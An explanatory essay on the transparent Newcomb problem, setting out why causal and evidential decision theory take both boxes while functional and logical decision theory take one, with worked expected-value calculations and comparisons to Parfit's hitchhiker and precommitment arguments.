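# Why functional and logical decision theory take one box in the transparent Newcomb problem

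## What is the transparent Newcomb problem, and why do the two standard theories take both boxes?

The transparent Newcomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how a rational agent should choose. An agent can take both of two see-through boxes or only box B. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $1,000,000. A reliable predictor put the million in box B earlier, only because it expected her to leave box A behind. Most people who consider the case think she should take both boxes, since she can see the money and nothing she does now can make it vanish. The two standard theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), agree. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a rival theory on which she should take only box B.

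### Newcomb's original problem

The puzzle is a variation on Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised the original, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. In the original, box A is transparent and box B is opaque. A predictor that is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected the agent to take only that box, left it empty if it expected her to take both, and then went away. Philosophers call taking only box B "one-boxing" and taking both boxes "two-boxing".

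Followers of CDT and EDT both maximise expected utility. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and pick the act with the highest total. For an act *a* and an observation *x*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that total as

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is the worth of an outcome (here simply dollars), and P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) is the probability of *o* in a hypothetical scenario where the agent does *a* after observing *x*. The theories differ over how she should construct that scenario.

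Under EDT, she treats her own act as evidence. The hooked arrow becomes ordinary conditional probability, P(*o* | *x*, *a*), and the best act is the one she would be gladdest to learn she had done, given everything she already knows. Under CDT, she imagines intervening to change the act, holds fixed everything the act does not cause, and works out what follows. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, part of an online reference work that sets out Yudkowsky's views, illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is obviously true, because somebody shot him. Most people reject the much bolder claim "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have." An evidential agent reasons with the first kind of conditional, and a causal agent reasons with the second.

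When box B is opaque, the two theories give different answers. If an evidential agent learned that she had one-boxed, she would be 99% confident that B is full, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. If she learned that she had two-boxed, she would be only 1% confident that B is full, so two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore one-boxes. A causal agent already gives some probability *p* to B's being full, and her act cannot change *p*. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so she two-boxes whatever *p* is.

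### A rule about full boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem, box B is transparent too, so before she chooses, the agent can see what the predictor expected of her. The rule for filling box B must therefore be more careful. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave box A behind *upon seeing that both boxes are full*.

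Without the extra clause, the rule would be to fill box B if and only if the agent is going to one-box. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that no predictor, however skilled, could follow that rule for every possible agent. Take an agent who two-boxes when she sees a full box B and one-boxes when she sees an empty one. If the predictor fills the box, she two-boxes, and it should have left the box empty. If it leaves the box empty, she one-boxes, and it should have filled it. An agent with the reverse habit causes a milder difficulty, because filling the box and leaving it empty would both turn out to be correct, and the rule doesn't determine which the predictor should do.

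The table shows this for all four possible policies, assuming that the predictor makes no mistakes. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might see.

| If B is full, she | If B is empty, she | Simple rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxes | one-boxes | B full | B full |
| one-boxes | two-boxes | either filling fits | B full |
| two-boxes | one-boxes | no filling fits | B empty |
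| two-boxes | two-boxes | B empty | B empty |

Under the conditional rule, the prediction is only about what someone would do if she saw that box B was full. So if the predictor leaves B empty for someone who would have taken only B had she seen the million in it, the predictor has made a mistake, even if she then sensibly takes both boxes and so appears to confirm the prediction.

Arbital also makes the predictor fallible. It has been right in a couple of dozen games but not in a thousand, or it is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. If the predictor were infallible, an agent who saw that box B was full could be certain that she would leave box A behind. Considering whether to take both would then mean reasoning about an act she knows is impossible, which is a different puzzle. It is a particular problem for EDT, because probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are normally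 undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares have the evidential agent ignore acts of probability zero, so she would take one box only because she had no other act left to consider. A small error rate avoids these problems because it makes two-boxing in front of a full box unlikely but possible.

The predictor's accuracy can be checked only in games where box B is full, since only those games show what people do when they see the million. Arbital adds that some players who found B empty indignantly insisted that they would have left the $1,000 if B had been full. Given the predictor's record in games where B was full, they are probably wrong.

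An agent who can see inside box B can see what the predictor forecast, and she could exploit that. Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota with a scheme in which the agent has until evening to choose and resolves to one-box if and only if the S&P 500 share index rises that day. A full box B then reliably indicates that the market will rise, and she can buy call options (bets on rising prices) that may earn her far more than a million. The debate over the problem leaves such schemes aside and concerns an agent who simply looks and chooses.

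### The choice in front of a full box

Suppose a causal agent looks and sees the million in box B. Her probability *p* that B is full is now 1, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If B had been empty, one-boxing would have been worth nothing and two-boxing $1,000. She already knew that two-boxing would leave her $1,000 better off in either case, so seeing the contents doesn't change her choice.

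Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, illustrates the force of this reasoning with a version of the story from the philosopher James Joyce. A psychologist stops you on the way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. Last Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he thought you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he thought you would accept. In the transparent variant he also tells you, before you answer, whether he made the deposit. Whichever he tells you, accepting leaves you $1,000 richer than refusing would, because refusing doesn't seem able to change a bank balance you already know.

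The evidential agent, by contrast, switches from one-boxing to two-boxing in the transparent problem. In the opaque problem, one-boxing was evidence that box B held the million. Now she can see that box B is full, so the probability that it is full is 1 whether she takes one box or both. Her choice is no longer evidence about the million, only about whether she also gets the thousand. Her expected payoffs under EDT are therefore the same as under CDT, $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing, so she takes both.

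The 99% correlation between her choice and the contents still holds, but it is now evidence about whether the predictor has erred, not about what is in the box. Before looking, she could expect box B to be full on one in a hundred of the occasions when she two-boxes. Now that she has seen it full, she knows that if she two-boxes, this is one of those rare occasions. In Arbital's version, an evidential agent who imagines learning that she two-boxed concludes that the predictor has made its first mistake, not that her eyes are deceiving her and the box is really empty.

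The predictor expects a follower of either theory to take both boxes if she sees that both are full, so it leaves box B empty. Because the predictor is right 99% of the time, CDT and EDT agents find B empty 99 times in 100 and leave with $1,000. They average $11,000, nearly all of it from the rare cases in which the predictor errs and fills B. When both boxes are full, taking both does yield $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000, but agents who act on that comparison rarely see two full boxes.

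### Who ends up rich

The case matters because it doesn't fit the usual picture of the two theories. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", as David Lewis reported in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Lewis, a two-boxer, replied, following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, that a good enough predictor can reserve its riches for irrational people, and that their wealth is then no evidence of how one ought to choose.

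CDT does better than EDT in the smoking lesion problem, which imagines that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT agents don't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. CDT agents smoke and enjoy it at no extra risk. EDT does better in the standard Newcomb problem, where agents who take one box end up richer, but in the transparent version it recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

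This is wrong, because followers of EDT one-box when they cannot see into box B and two-box when they can, so making the box transparent costs them the million. Greene observes that in a world of transparent problems, causal and evidential agents both tend to end up poor, and a follower of some other theory could ask them both why they aren't rich.

Lewis argued that no predictor could openly reward choices that are irrational by EDT's standards, as Newcomb's predictor does with choices that are irrational by CDT's. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million dollars only for those it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standards. Making the rewarded choice would then be evidence that the million is there, so the choice would become rational by EDT's standards and no longer qualify for the reward. Lewis concluded that the story contradicts itself, and that a predictor could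 reward this kind of irrationality only by surprise. The transparent problem comes very close to what he ruled out, because its predictor openly rewards people who would make a choice that is irrational by EDT's standards when they make it. Lewis's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the chooser's confidence in the million still depends on which choice she supposes she will make. Once she has seen the money, her confidence is the same either way.

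An evidential agent does badly here, however, only if she cannot avoid seeing the contents. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells describes a variant called Viewcomb, in which the agent may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. A causal agent looks and takes both boxes. An evidential agent foresees that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she finds, which would be evidence that the opaque box is empty, so she pays the fee. With a predictor that is 90% reliable, choosing without looking is worth $900,000 to her and choosing after looking is worth $101,000, so she will pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. Wells notes that even after the fee, evidential agents finish richer on average than causal ones.

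### Where the problem comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent problem to the computer scientist Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* appeared in 2006. The idea of letting the agent see the money is older. Greene quotes a variant from Gibbard and Harper in which the subject first takes the contents of the opaque box and learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the other $1,000 as well. Their paper dates from 1978, and Wells lists it as the earliest of half a dozen discussions of such cases. (The word "transparent" can mislead in the older literature. Greene warns that Gauthier and Parfit, among others, use it of agents whom others can predict, and not of boxes.)

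Drescher's distinctive contributions, described in his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, were an explicit procedure for the predictor and an argument for leaving the thousand dollars. In the original problem, the predictor simulates the agent, and the opaque lid keeps her from learning the result, so the simulation need not predict its own outcome. A transparent box would reveal the result. Drescher's predictor therefore runs the simulation on the tentative presumption that the agent sees a million dollars, and puts the money in the large box only if the simulated agent takes that box alone.

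Drescher argues for one-boxing by comparing it to raising his hand. He assumes a deterministic universe and calls a past state of the world a P-state if the laws of physics lead from it to his right hand going up a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, the world was in a P-state a billion years ago, and otherwise it was not. He doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but he claims to have as much choice about whether the world was in a P-state as about whether he raises his hand. He applies the same reasoning to the million. If the agent were to take both boxes, the earlier state of the world would have been one that leads to her taking both, the predictor would have detected this, and box B would not contain the million, "even though in fact it does, and even though that can't change".

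A reviewer of *Good and Real* described Drescher's position as the view that it can be rational to act for the sake of something you know is already true, and admitted that Drescher's attempt to make this intuitive had failed on a first reading. Drescher himself called the prescription shockingly counter-intuitive. He also granted that a fully convincing argument would need a theory of what "would be" true "if" an agent acted otherwise, which his talk did not supply.

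## How does functional decision theory reach one box when the million is already in view?

Functional decision theory (FDT) supplies what Drescher's argument for leaving the thousand dollars lacked, an account of what would be true if the agent acted otherwise. An FDT agent treats her decision process as a mathematical function, a fixed rule that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as input and returns an act. For each act open to her, she imagines that the function returns it and works out what else would then be different. She then picks the act whose imagined world is best. The prediction is one of the things that would be different, because the predictor made it by working out what this same function returns. So when she sees two full boxes and imagines taking both, she imagines a world in which box B was probably empty from the start.

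### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and neither affects the other. But someone who sees 7336 on one can be nearly sure that the other shows 7336 too, and if the sum came to something else, both would show that instead. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function.

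A calculator built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves would agree with ours, so the agreement doesn't require a common cause such as the shared history of calculators on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, if a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator shows, she would have written something else had it shown something else. Mere correlation isn't subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink had the scribe bought a green one.

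Newcomb's predictor has a representation of the agent, perhaps a mental model, a page of notes or a computer simulation. To the extent that this representation is accurate, the prediction and the choice match for the same reason that the two calculators do. Errors weaken the connection without removing it, just as a cosmic ray might make one calculator display the wrong number. No signal travels back in time, and the agent doesn't believe one does. In the smoking problem, by contrast, the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning. Her risk of cancer is the same when she imagines deciding differently, so under FDT she smokes.

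A function has only one output for a given input, so all but one of the worlds the agent imagines are logically impossible, like a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles and have no agreed theory of them.

### The formula

FDT's formula modifies CDT's, and both use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of representing causes and effects as a graph with arrows between them. Yudkowsky borrows one of Pearl's examples in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Someone who notices that the sprinkler is on learns something about the season, and therefore about the chance of rain, but she learns nothing about either if she turns it on herself. Pearl writes her intervention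 as do(sprinkler = on). To find its effects, he cuts the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, sets the sprinkler to "on", and recalculates only what the sprinkler affects, which is whether the pavement is wet and slippery.

In this notation the two theories are:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(F(x) = a)]

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph, x for what she has observed and V for the money she ends up with. E is the expected value, and argmaxₐ picks the act *a* that makes it highest. F(x) is a node in her graph that represents the output of her own decision function when the observation is x. (Yudkowsky and Soares write this node as FDT(P, G, x) with the letters underlined, to distinguish the node in her model from the actual output.)

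A causal agent intervenes on ACT, her physical act, which leaves the prediction unchanged. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function. Arrows run from that node to both her act and the prediction, so the two change together.

An FDT agent also uses what she sees differently from a causal agent. A causal agent conditions her whole model on the observation, so once she has seen that box B is full, it is full in every scenario she considers. An FDT agent uses the observation only to determine which node to set, F(full) if she sees that B is full and F(empty) if she sees that it is empty. When choosing, she leaves her other probabilities as they were before she looked, including the probability that B is full.

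Her model contains a node for the very function that uses the model, which may seem circular. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she can have a node for the function's output without knowing its value, and that a theorem the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. They are more worried about where the graph comes from, because the formula takes a correct graph as given. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no comparable method for subjunctive dependence, and they called finding one perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

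### The calculation in front of a full box

Suppose she sees the million, so the node to set is F(full). In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for the transparent problem, the prediction depends on F(full) and on whether the predictor is accurate this time, which it is with probability 0.99. The prediction fixes the contents of box B, which fix what she sees and therefore whether F(full) or F(empty) controls her act. Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes if B were empty.

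She first sets F(full) to one-boxing. With probability 0.99 the predictor is accurate and fills box B, and she takes $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 it errs and leaves B empty. She then acts on F(empty) and gets $1,000 with probability *q*. One-boxing is therefore worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*.

Next she sets F(full) to two-boxing. With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and leaves B empty, so again she gets $1,000 with probability *q*. With probability 0.01 it wrongly fills B and she takes $1,001,000. Two-boxing is worth

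0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*.

One-boxing is better whatever *q* is. The correct value of *q* turns out to be 1, which makes the totals $990,010 and $11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares's text contains two slips. They misprint $10,010 as "$110,00". They also list "OBS = full" beside the intervention in the expression to be maximised, although their general formula has no such term and their calculation doesn't condition on it. The second slip is more confusing because conditioning on "OBS = full" would reverse the verdict. If the agent discarded every world in which B is empty, two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead, as it does under CDT.

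The agent reasons this way while believing that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the worlds she imagines to notes on scratch paper, which she uses to rank her options and which are not beliefs about her situation. She compares how things go if her current reasoning ends in "one box" with how they go if it ends in "both". If it ended in "both", she would probably have seen an empty box, and this reasoning would never have controlled what she did.

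One-boxing is still the better policy when the predictor is much less accurate than 99%. Suppose it is right with probability *r*, whichever way she would choose, and she takes both boxes when B is empty. One-boxing on a full box is then worth *r* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × $1,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − *r*) × $1,001,000 + *r* × $1,000. One-boxing is worth more when *r* is greater than 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%, provided that the predictor's small advantage over a coin toss comes from modelling her decision function and not from coincidence. The threshold is slightly higher in the opaque problem, at 50.05%, because a one-boxer whom the predictor misjudges there gets nothing, while in the transparent problem she can see that B is empty and take the thousand.

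### What she does when box B is empty

If she sees an empty box B, the node to set is F(empty). No arrow runs from it to the prediction, because the predictor asked only what she would do in front of a full box. Changing F(empty) can't make the million more likely and affects only whether she leaves with $1,000 or nothing, so she takes both boxes, and *q* is 1. An agent who one-boxes when B is full finds it empty 1% of the time, so taking both boxes in that case adds $10 to her average payoff.

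The right behaviour would be different if the predictor followed a different rule. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares predictors that simulate the agent in front of a full box, an empty box, or both. The essay assumes a perfect predictor, but the table gives the average payoffs for one that is right 99% of the time about the behaviour its rule depends on.

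| If B is full, she | If B is empty, she | Rule: fill B if she would leave A on seeing B full | Rule: fill B if she would leave A on seeing B empty | Rule: fill B if she would leave A in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxes | one-boxes | $990,000 | $990,000 | **$990,000** |
| one-boxes | two-boxes | **$990,010** | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| two-boxes | one-boxes | $10,010 | **$990,990** | $10,010 |
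| two-boxes | two-boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Suppose the predictor considered only what the agent would do on seeing box B empty. Under FDT, she should then leave the thousand in box A when B is empty and take both boxes when B is full, because an FDT agent leaves box A behind only where the prediction depends on her doing so.

If the predictor requires her to leave box A whether B is full or empty, the best policy is to leave the thousand even when she sees that B is empty. She then gets nothing on the rare occasions when the predictor errs and B is empty. Demski argues for this policy in *Coherent Care*, on the grounds that agents who would leave the small box even when the large one is empty end up with more money. A commenter replied that the predictor considers only what she would do on seeing a full box, so she should obviously take both boxes when B is empty. The commenter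 is right under the rule that Arbital and Yudkowsky and Soares use. Demski's conclusion holds only if the predictor's rule also covers the empty box.

### Updating first, or choosing a policy

FDT belongs to a family of theories that Arbital calls logical decision theory (LDT). In all of them, the agent chooses as if she controlled the logical output of her decision algorithm. Arbital describes two ways that theories in this family arrive at one-boxing.

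One is timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier theory by Yudkowsky. A timeless agent does update on seeing that box B is full. She then asks what would have happened if her algorithm had output "take both". In her graph, the contents of B depend on the algorithm's output, so she recalculates them and concludes that B would have been empty.

Because she intervenes after updating, the box doesn't stay full in every world she imagines. She keeps only what the observation taught her about things that don't depend on her algorithm, such as whether the predictor was accurate today. Her decision therefore depends on what she expected herself to do. If she had been more than about 99% sure that she would take both boxes, a full box B would suggest that the predictor had made a mistake. She would then calculate that box B would be empty if she one-boxed and full if she two-boxed, so she would take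 both. An agent who knows that she follows TDT, and that its followers one-box here, doesn't have this problem.

An updateless agent arrives at one-boxing by choosing a policy. She ranks whole policies by the probabilities she held before she looked, and then does what the best one prescribes for what she sees. Under the standard rule, the best policy is the one worth $990,010 in the table, and it prescribes one-boxing in front of a full box. Arbital writes FDT itself in this form:

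Q(s) = [argmax_π Σ U(o) × P(Q = π ▷ o)](s)

Here Q is the agent's algorithm, s is what she observes, π is a policy, and P(Q = π ▷ o) is the probability of outcome o on the supposition that Q logically outputs π. The (s) at the end applies the chosen policy to the actual observation.

TDT and the updateless theories give different answers in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays her $10,000 only if it expects that she would have paid the $100 on tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. A timeless agent updates on this, and since the coin doesn't depend on her algorithm, it is still tails in every world she considers. Paying would only lose her $100, so she refuses. An updateless agent compares the policies by their expected value before the toss. Paying on tails was worth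 half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing, so she pays.

Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* distinguishes TDT from updateless theories by which problems each treats as fair. For TDT, a problem is fair if the agent's payoff depends only on how she behaves given the observations she actually makes. For updateless theories, the payoff may also depend on how she would have behaved given other observations. In the mugging, for example, what she receives on heads depends on what she would have done on tails.

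In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares formalise FDT so that the agent doesn't update on her observation, but she chooses a single act rather than a policy. They say in two footnotes that they prefer a version in which she chooses a policy. They use the simpler version because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. In *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, riceissa (2019) gives an example in which two copies of an agent receive different numbers and win only if one picks A and the other picks B. Agents who choose single acts both pick A, while agents who choose policies can assign a different letter to each number.

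Under the strictest rule in the table, whether an agent evaluates single acts or whole policies seems to matter even when she is the only agent. Suppose the predictor fills B only if she would leave box A whether B is full or empty, and she is certain that she would take both boxes if B were empty. Then two-boxing in response to a full box is worth $11,000, and one-boxing is worth $10,990. If she is certain that she would take both full boxes, two-boxing is also the better response to an empty one. Choosing one act at a time, she can get stuck on always two-boxing, but if she compared whole policies she would choose always one-boxing, which is worth $990,000.

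Decision theories in this family can also differ in how the agent should imagine a different output. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, wrote in a comment on riceissa's post that FDT's graphs were unappealing. Dai would rather have the agent treat "this source code outputs this policy" as a logical statement she is uncertain about, and condition on it as she would on evidence. Dai found this simpler and knew of no compelling argument for the graphs.

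### Using the box as a forecast

The predictor has to anticipate whatever will determine the agent's choice when she sees a full box, and she can decide what that will be. The stock-market scheme works because, once she has resolved to one-box only if the S&P 500 rises that day, the predictor has to forecast the market to predict her choice.

Arbital adds that she can also learn from an empty box. She can infer that she would have taken both boxes had B been full, which under her resolution means that the market will fall. She can then buy put options (bets on falling prices). This works only if her purchases don't affect the market's movement that day, and if she would have made the same resolution whether she saw a full box or an empty one.

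If the market rises on half of all days, the forecast costs her nearly $490,000 on average, because she finds the million only about half as often as someone who always one-boxes. Her trades must earn more than that for the plan to be worthwhile. She must also be someone who will keep her resolution in the evening, when the market has risen and both full boxes are still in front of her. If she would take both anyway, the predictor will have foreseen it, and box B will almost always be empty whatever the market does.

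## Is one-boxing the same choice as paying in Parfit's hitchhiker, and does that make it rational?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing by comparing it with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a stranded traveller must pay for her rescue after it has happened. Some philosophers think she should pay but would take both full boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is inconsistent, because the two choices are the same. The payoffs match exactly, but that supports one-boxing only if paying is rational, and not merely what people with a useful disposition end up doing.

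### A lift out of the desert

In Parfit's original story, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver a great reward for taking him home, where he keeps his money. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can tell, and he stays in the desert.

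In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying in the desert is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. A causal agent who reached the city would see nothing to gain by paying. An evidential agent would not pay either, because she would already know she was safe, and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver nearly always leaves them in the desert.

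An FDT agent pays. According to Arbital, she reaches the city and asks what would have happened if her algorithm had returned "refuse" there, and concludes that she would have died in the desert. She reasons the same way in front of a full box.

Each outcome in one story has a counterpart in the other.

| With the boxes | Payoff | In the desert | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is full and she takes only B | $1,000,000 | The driver rescues her and she pays | −$1,000 |
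| B is full and she takes both | $1,001,000 | The driver rescues her and she refuses | $0 |
| B is empty and she takes both | $1,000 | The driver leaves her | −$1,000,000 |

Each payoff in the transparent Newcomb problem is $1,001,000 higher than the matching payoff in Parfit's hitchhiker, and adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change which choice is best. Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time about both payers and refusers. A policy of paying is then worth 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000. Paying is better by $979,010. The difference is the same in the transparent Newcomb problem, where a one-boxer expects $990,010 and a two-boxer expects $11,000.

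Because the two problems match, someone who is sure that the hitchhiker should pay has a reason to one-box, but someone who is sure that two-boxing is right has an equally good reason to think that a purely selfish hitchhiker should refuse to pay. CDT and EDT are consistent in this way, since both recommend refusing to pay and two-boxing.

### Promises, gratitude and lie detection

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two reasons why people judge the cases differently. One is vividness, since people notice the money left behind in the box case and the threat of death in the desert. The other is that the hitchhiker's case has moral overtones, because refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

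The moral difference may be more than framing, however. According to Arbital, the cases match only if the hitchhiker doesn't value keeping promises for its own sake. Most people do value keeping promises, and they may think she should pay for that reason. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, argues in his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* that someone designing a successful agent could keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. A causal agent who minds breaking her word more than losing $1,000 will pay the driver, who can foresee this and will rescue her. She will still take both boxes, because she has promised the predictor nothing. People who pay and two-box may therefore be following CDT with ordinary human values.

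A lie detector also differs from a predictor. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, points out that the hitchhiker's beliefs and intentions matter to the driver only as signs of what she will do. She might sincerely intend to pay and then change her mind at the cash machine. Greene contrasts this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you don't have to drink it to get the money. If a causal agent can give herself the intention, she should form it, collect the money and then drop it. That would not work if the billionaire paid only those he accurately predicted would drink. The hitchhiker's case matches the transparent Newcomb problem only if the driver can also predict whether she will pay.

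Another difference is that the hitchhiker meets the driver before the driver decides. According to CDT, she should bind herself to pay if she could, for example by taking a drug that would make her do it. Greene replies that this adds an act the original story assumes she doesn't have, which makes it a different decision problem.

Her presence when the prediction is made matters more to theories that give weight to actual resolutions. Under the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, agents should carry out plans they adopted because those plans were best at the time. A resolute hitchhiker can resolve in the desert to pay, and then do so. But as Greene notes in *Success-First Decision Theories*, the theory agrees with CDT when nobody has warned the agent of the prediction. If she first hears of the boxes when they are already full, she has made no resolution and takes both,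 even if the payoffs match those in the hitchhiker case.

The driver wants $1,000, so her motives are easier to understand than the predictor's. This makes Parfit's hitchhiker harder to dismiss as a contrivance for rewarding irrational people. Greene finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. Each would gain from the other's help, but whoever receives help first has no selfish reason to return it. Greene also mentions tenure, marriage, parole and security clearances, where people base large rewards on predictions of someone's future behaviour. In these everyday cases, though, keeping one's word usually protects a reputation or a relationship, so CDT can often recommend it too.

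### Acting as though bound

Yudkowsky and Soares also give three direct arguments for one-boxing, the first of which is about precommitment. If causal and evidential agents knew in advance that they would face the transparent problem, they would bind themselves to one-box. If binding themselves is rational, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though they were bound. Binding takes foresight and sometimes money. An FDT agent needs neither, because she already acts as she would have bound herself to act. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a correct decision theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends that agents stop using it for future problems of this kind if they can.

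Parfit had already considered and rejected arguments of this form. He imagines a robber who threatens to shoot Parfit's children one by one unless Parfit opens a safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats and torture no longer influence him, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug is rational, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is still there. But what Parfit does while on the drug is still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality", and concludes that a motive can be worth having even if it leads to irrational acts. On this view, the hitchhiker should become trustworthy if she can, but it is still irrational for her to pay.

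Another of Parfit's examples is closer to the transparent Newcomb problem. A man on a desert island has enslaved Parfit by threatening to blow up the island, and this man always carries out his threats. Parfit makes himself into someone who visibly ignores threats, and even makes himself believe that ignoring them is rational. This frees him, but the other man later forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit refuses and they both die. He says that refusing was not rational, even though it was rational to become someone who would refuse.

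An FDT agent would presumably disagree about the coconut. If such lapses are rare enough, refusing is part of the best policy, just as leaving the thousand dollars is. So the example shows what someone must accept if she infers that an act is rational because being disposed to do it is valuable, but it won't persuade anyone willing to accept that.

Parfit also has an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. Suppose a theory implies that we should adopt a belief that contradicts it. If the theory is true, the belief is false, and if the theory is false, its advice is no evidence for the belief. By this argument, the fact that CDT recommends binding oneself to one-boxing doesn't support one-boxing. Parfit also holds that a theory of rationality can be true even if it implies that people shouldn't believe it. On this view, the objection that CDT doesn't endorse its own use doesn't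 show that CDT is false.

Parfit accepts that, on this defence, he acts irrationally in the robbery if he doesn't take the drug and also after he takes it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to keep the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of action endorses. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says that an agent who has truly bound herself no longer decides anything when she reaches the boxes, and only carries out her plan. He concludes that a rational agent might end up one-boxing without ever rationally deciding to.

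### Paying for a blindfold

The second argument relies on the principle from economics that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B is full. An FDT agent wouldn't, because she keeps to the policy she would have chosen beforehand even after seeing the contents.

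The blindfold helps only if the predictor is forecasting what the agent will do while wearing it. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's own rule, the predictor forecasts what she would do *upon seeing* two full boxes, and covering her eyes doesn't change that. The argument works better for a problem like Wells's Viewcomb, where the predictor forecasts the choice she actually makes.

Even there, the argument counts against EDT but not CDT, since a causal agent has no reason to buy a blindfold. A defender of EDT can also give Parfit's answer. It would be useful for an agent to be someone whose choice doesn't change when she sees the million, but it doesn't follow that she should leave the thousand once she has seen the million.

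### Counting the winnings

The third argument is that one-boxing works, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the other two arguments get their force from it. They ask what theory you would want a beloved daughter to follow. They say you would be glad to hear that she follows FDT, because its followers get more of what they want, and that it would be strange if you had to hide the correct theory of rationality from her. The table shows the results for 100 agents of each kind if the predictor is right about exactly 99 of them.

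| | Find B full | Find B empty | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 99, who get $1,000,000 each | 1, who gets $1,000 | $99,001,000 |
| Two-boxers | 1, who gets $1,001,000 | 99, who get $1,000 each | $1,100,000 |

As a group, one-boxers are about 90 times richer than two-boxers, but only because far more of them find the million in B. Among agents who find B full, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more, and among those who find it empty, everyone gets the same amount.

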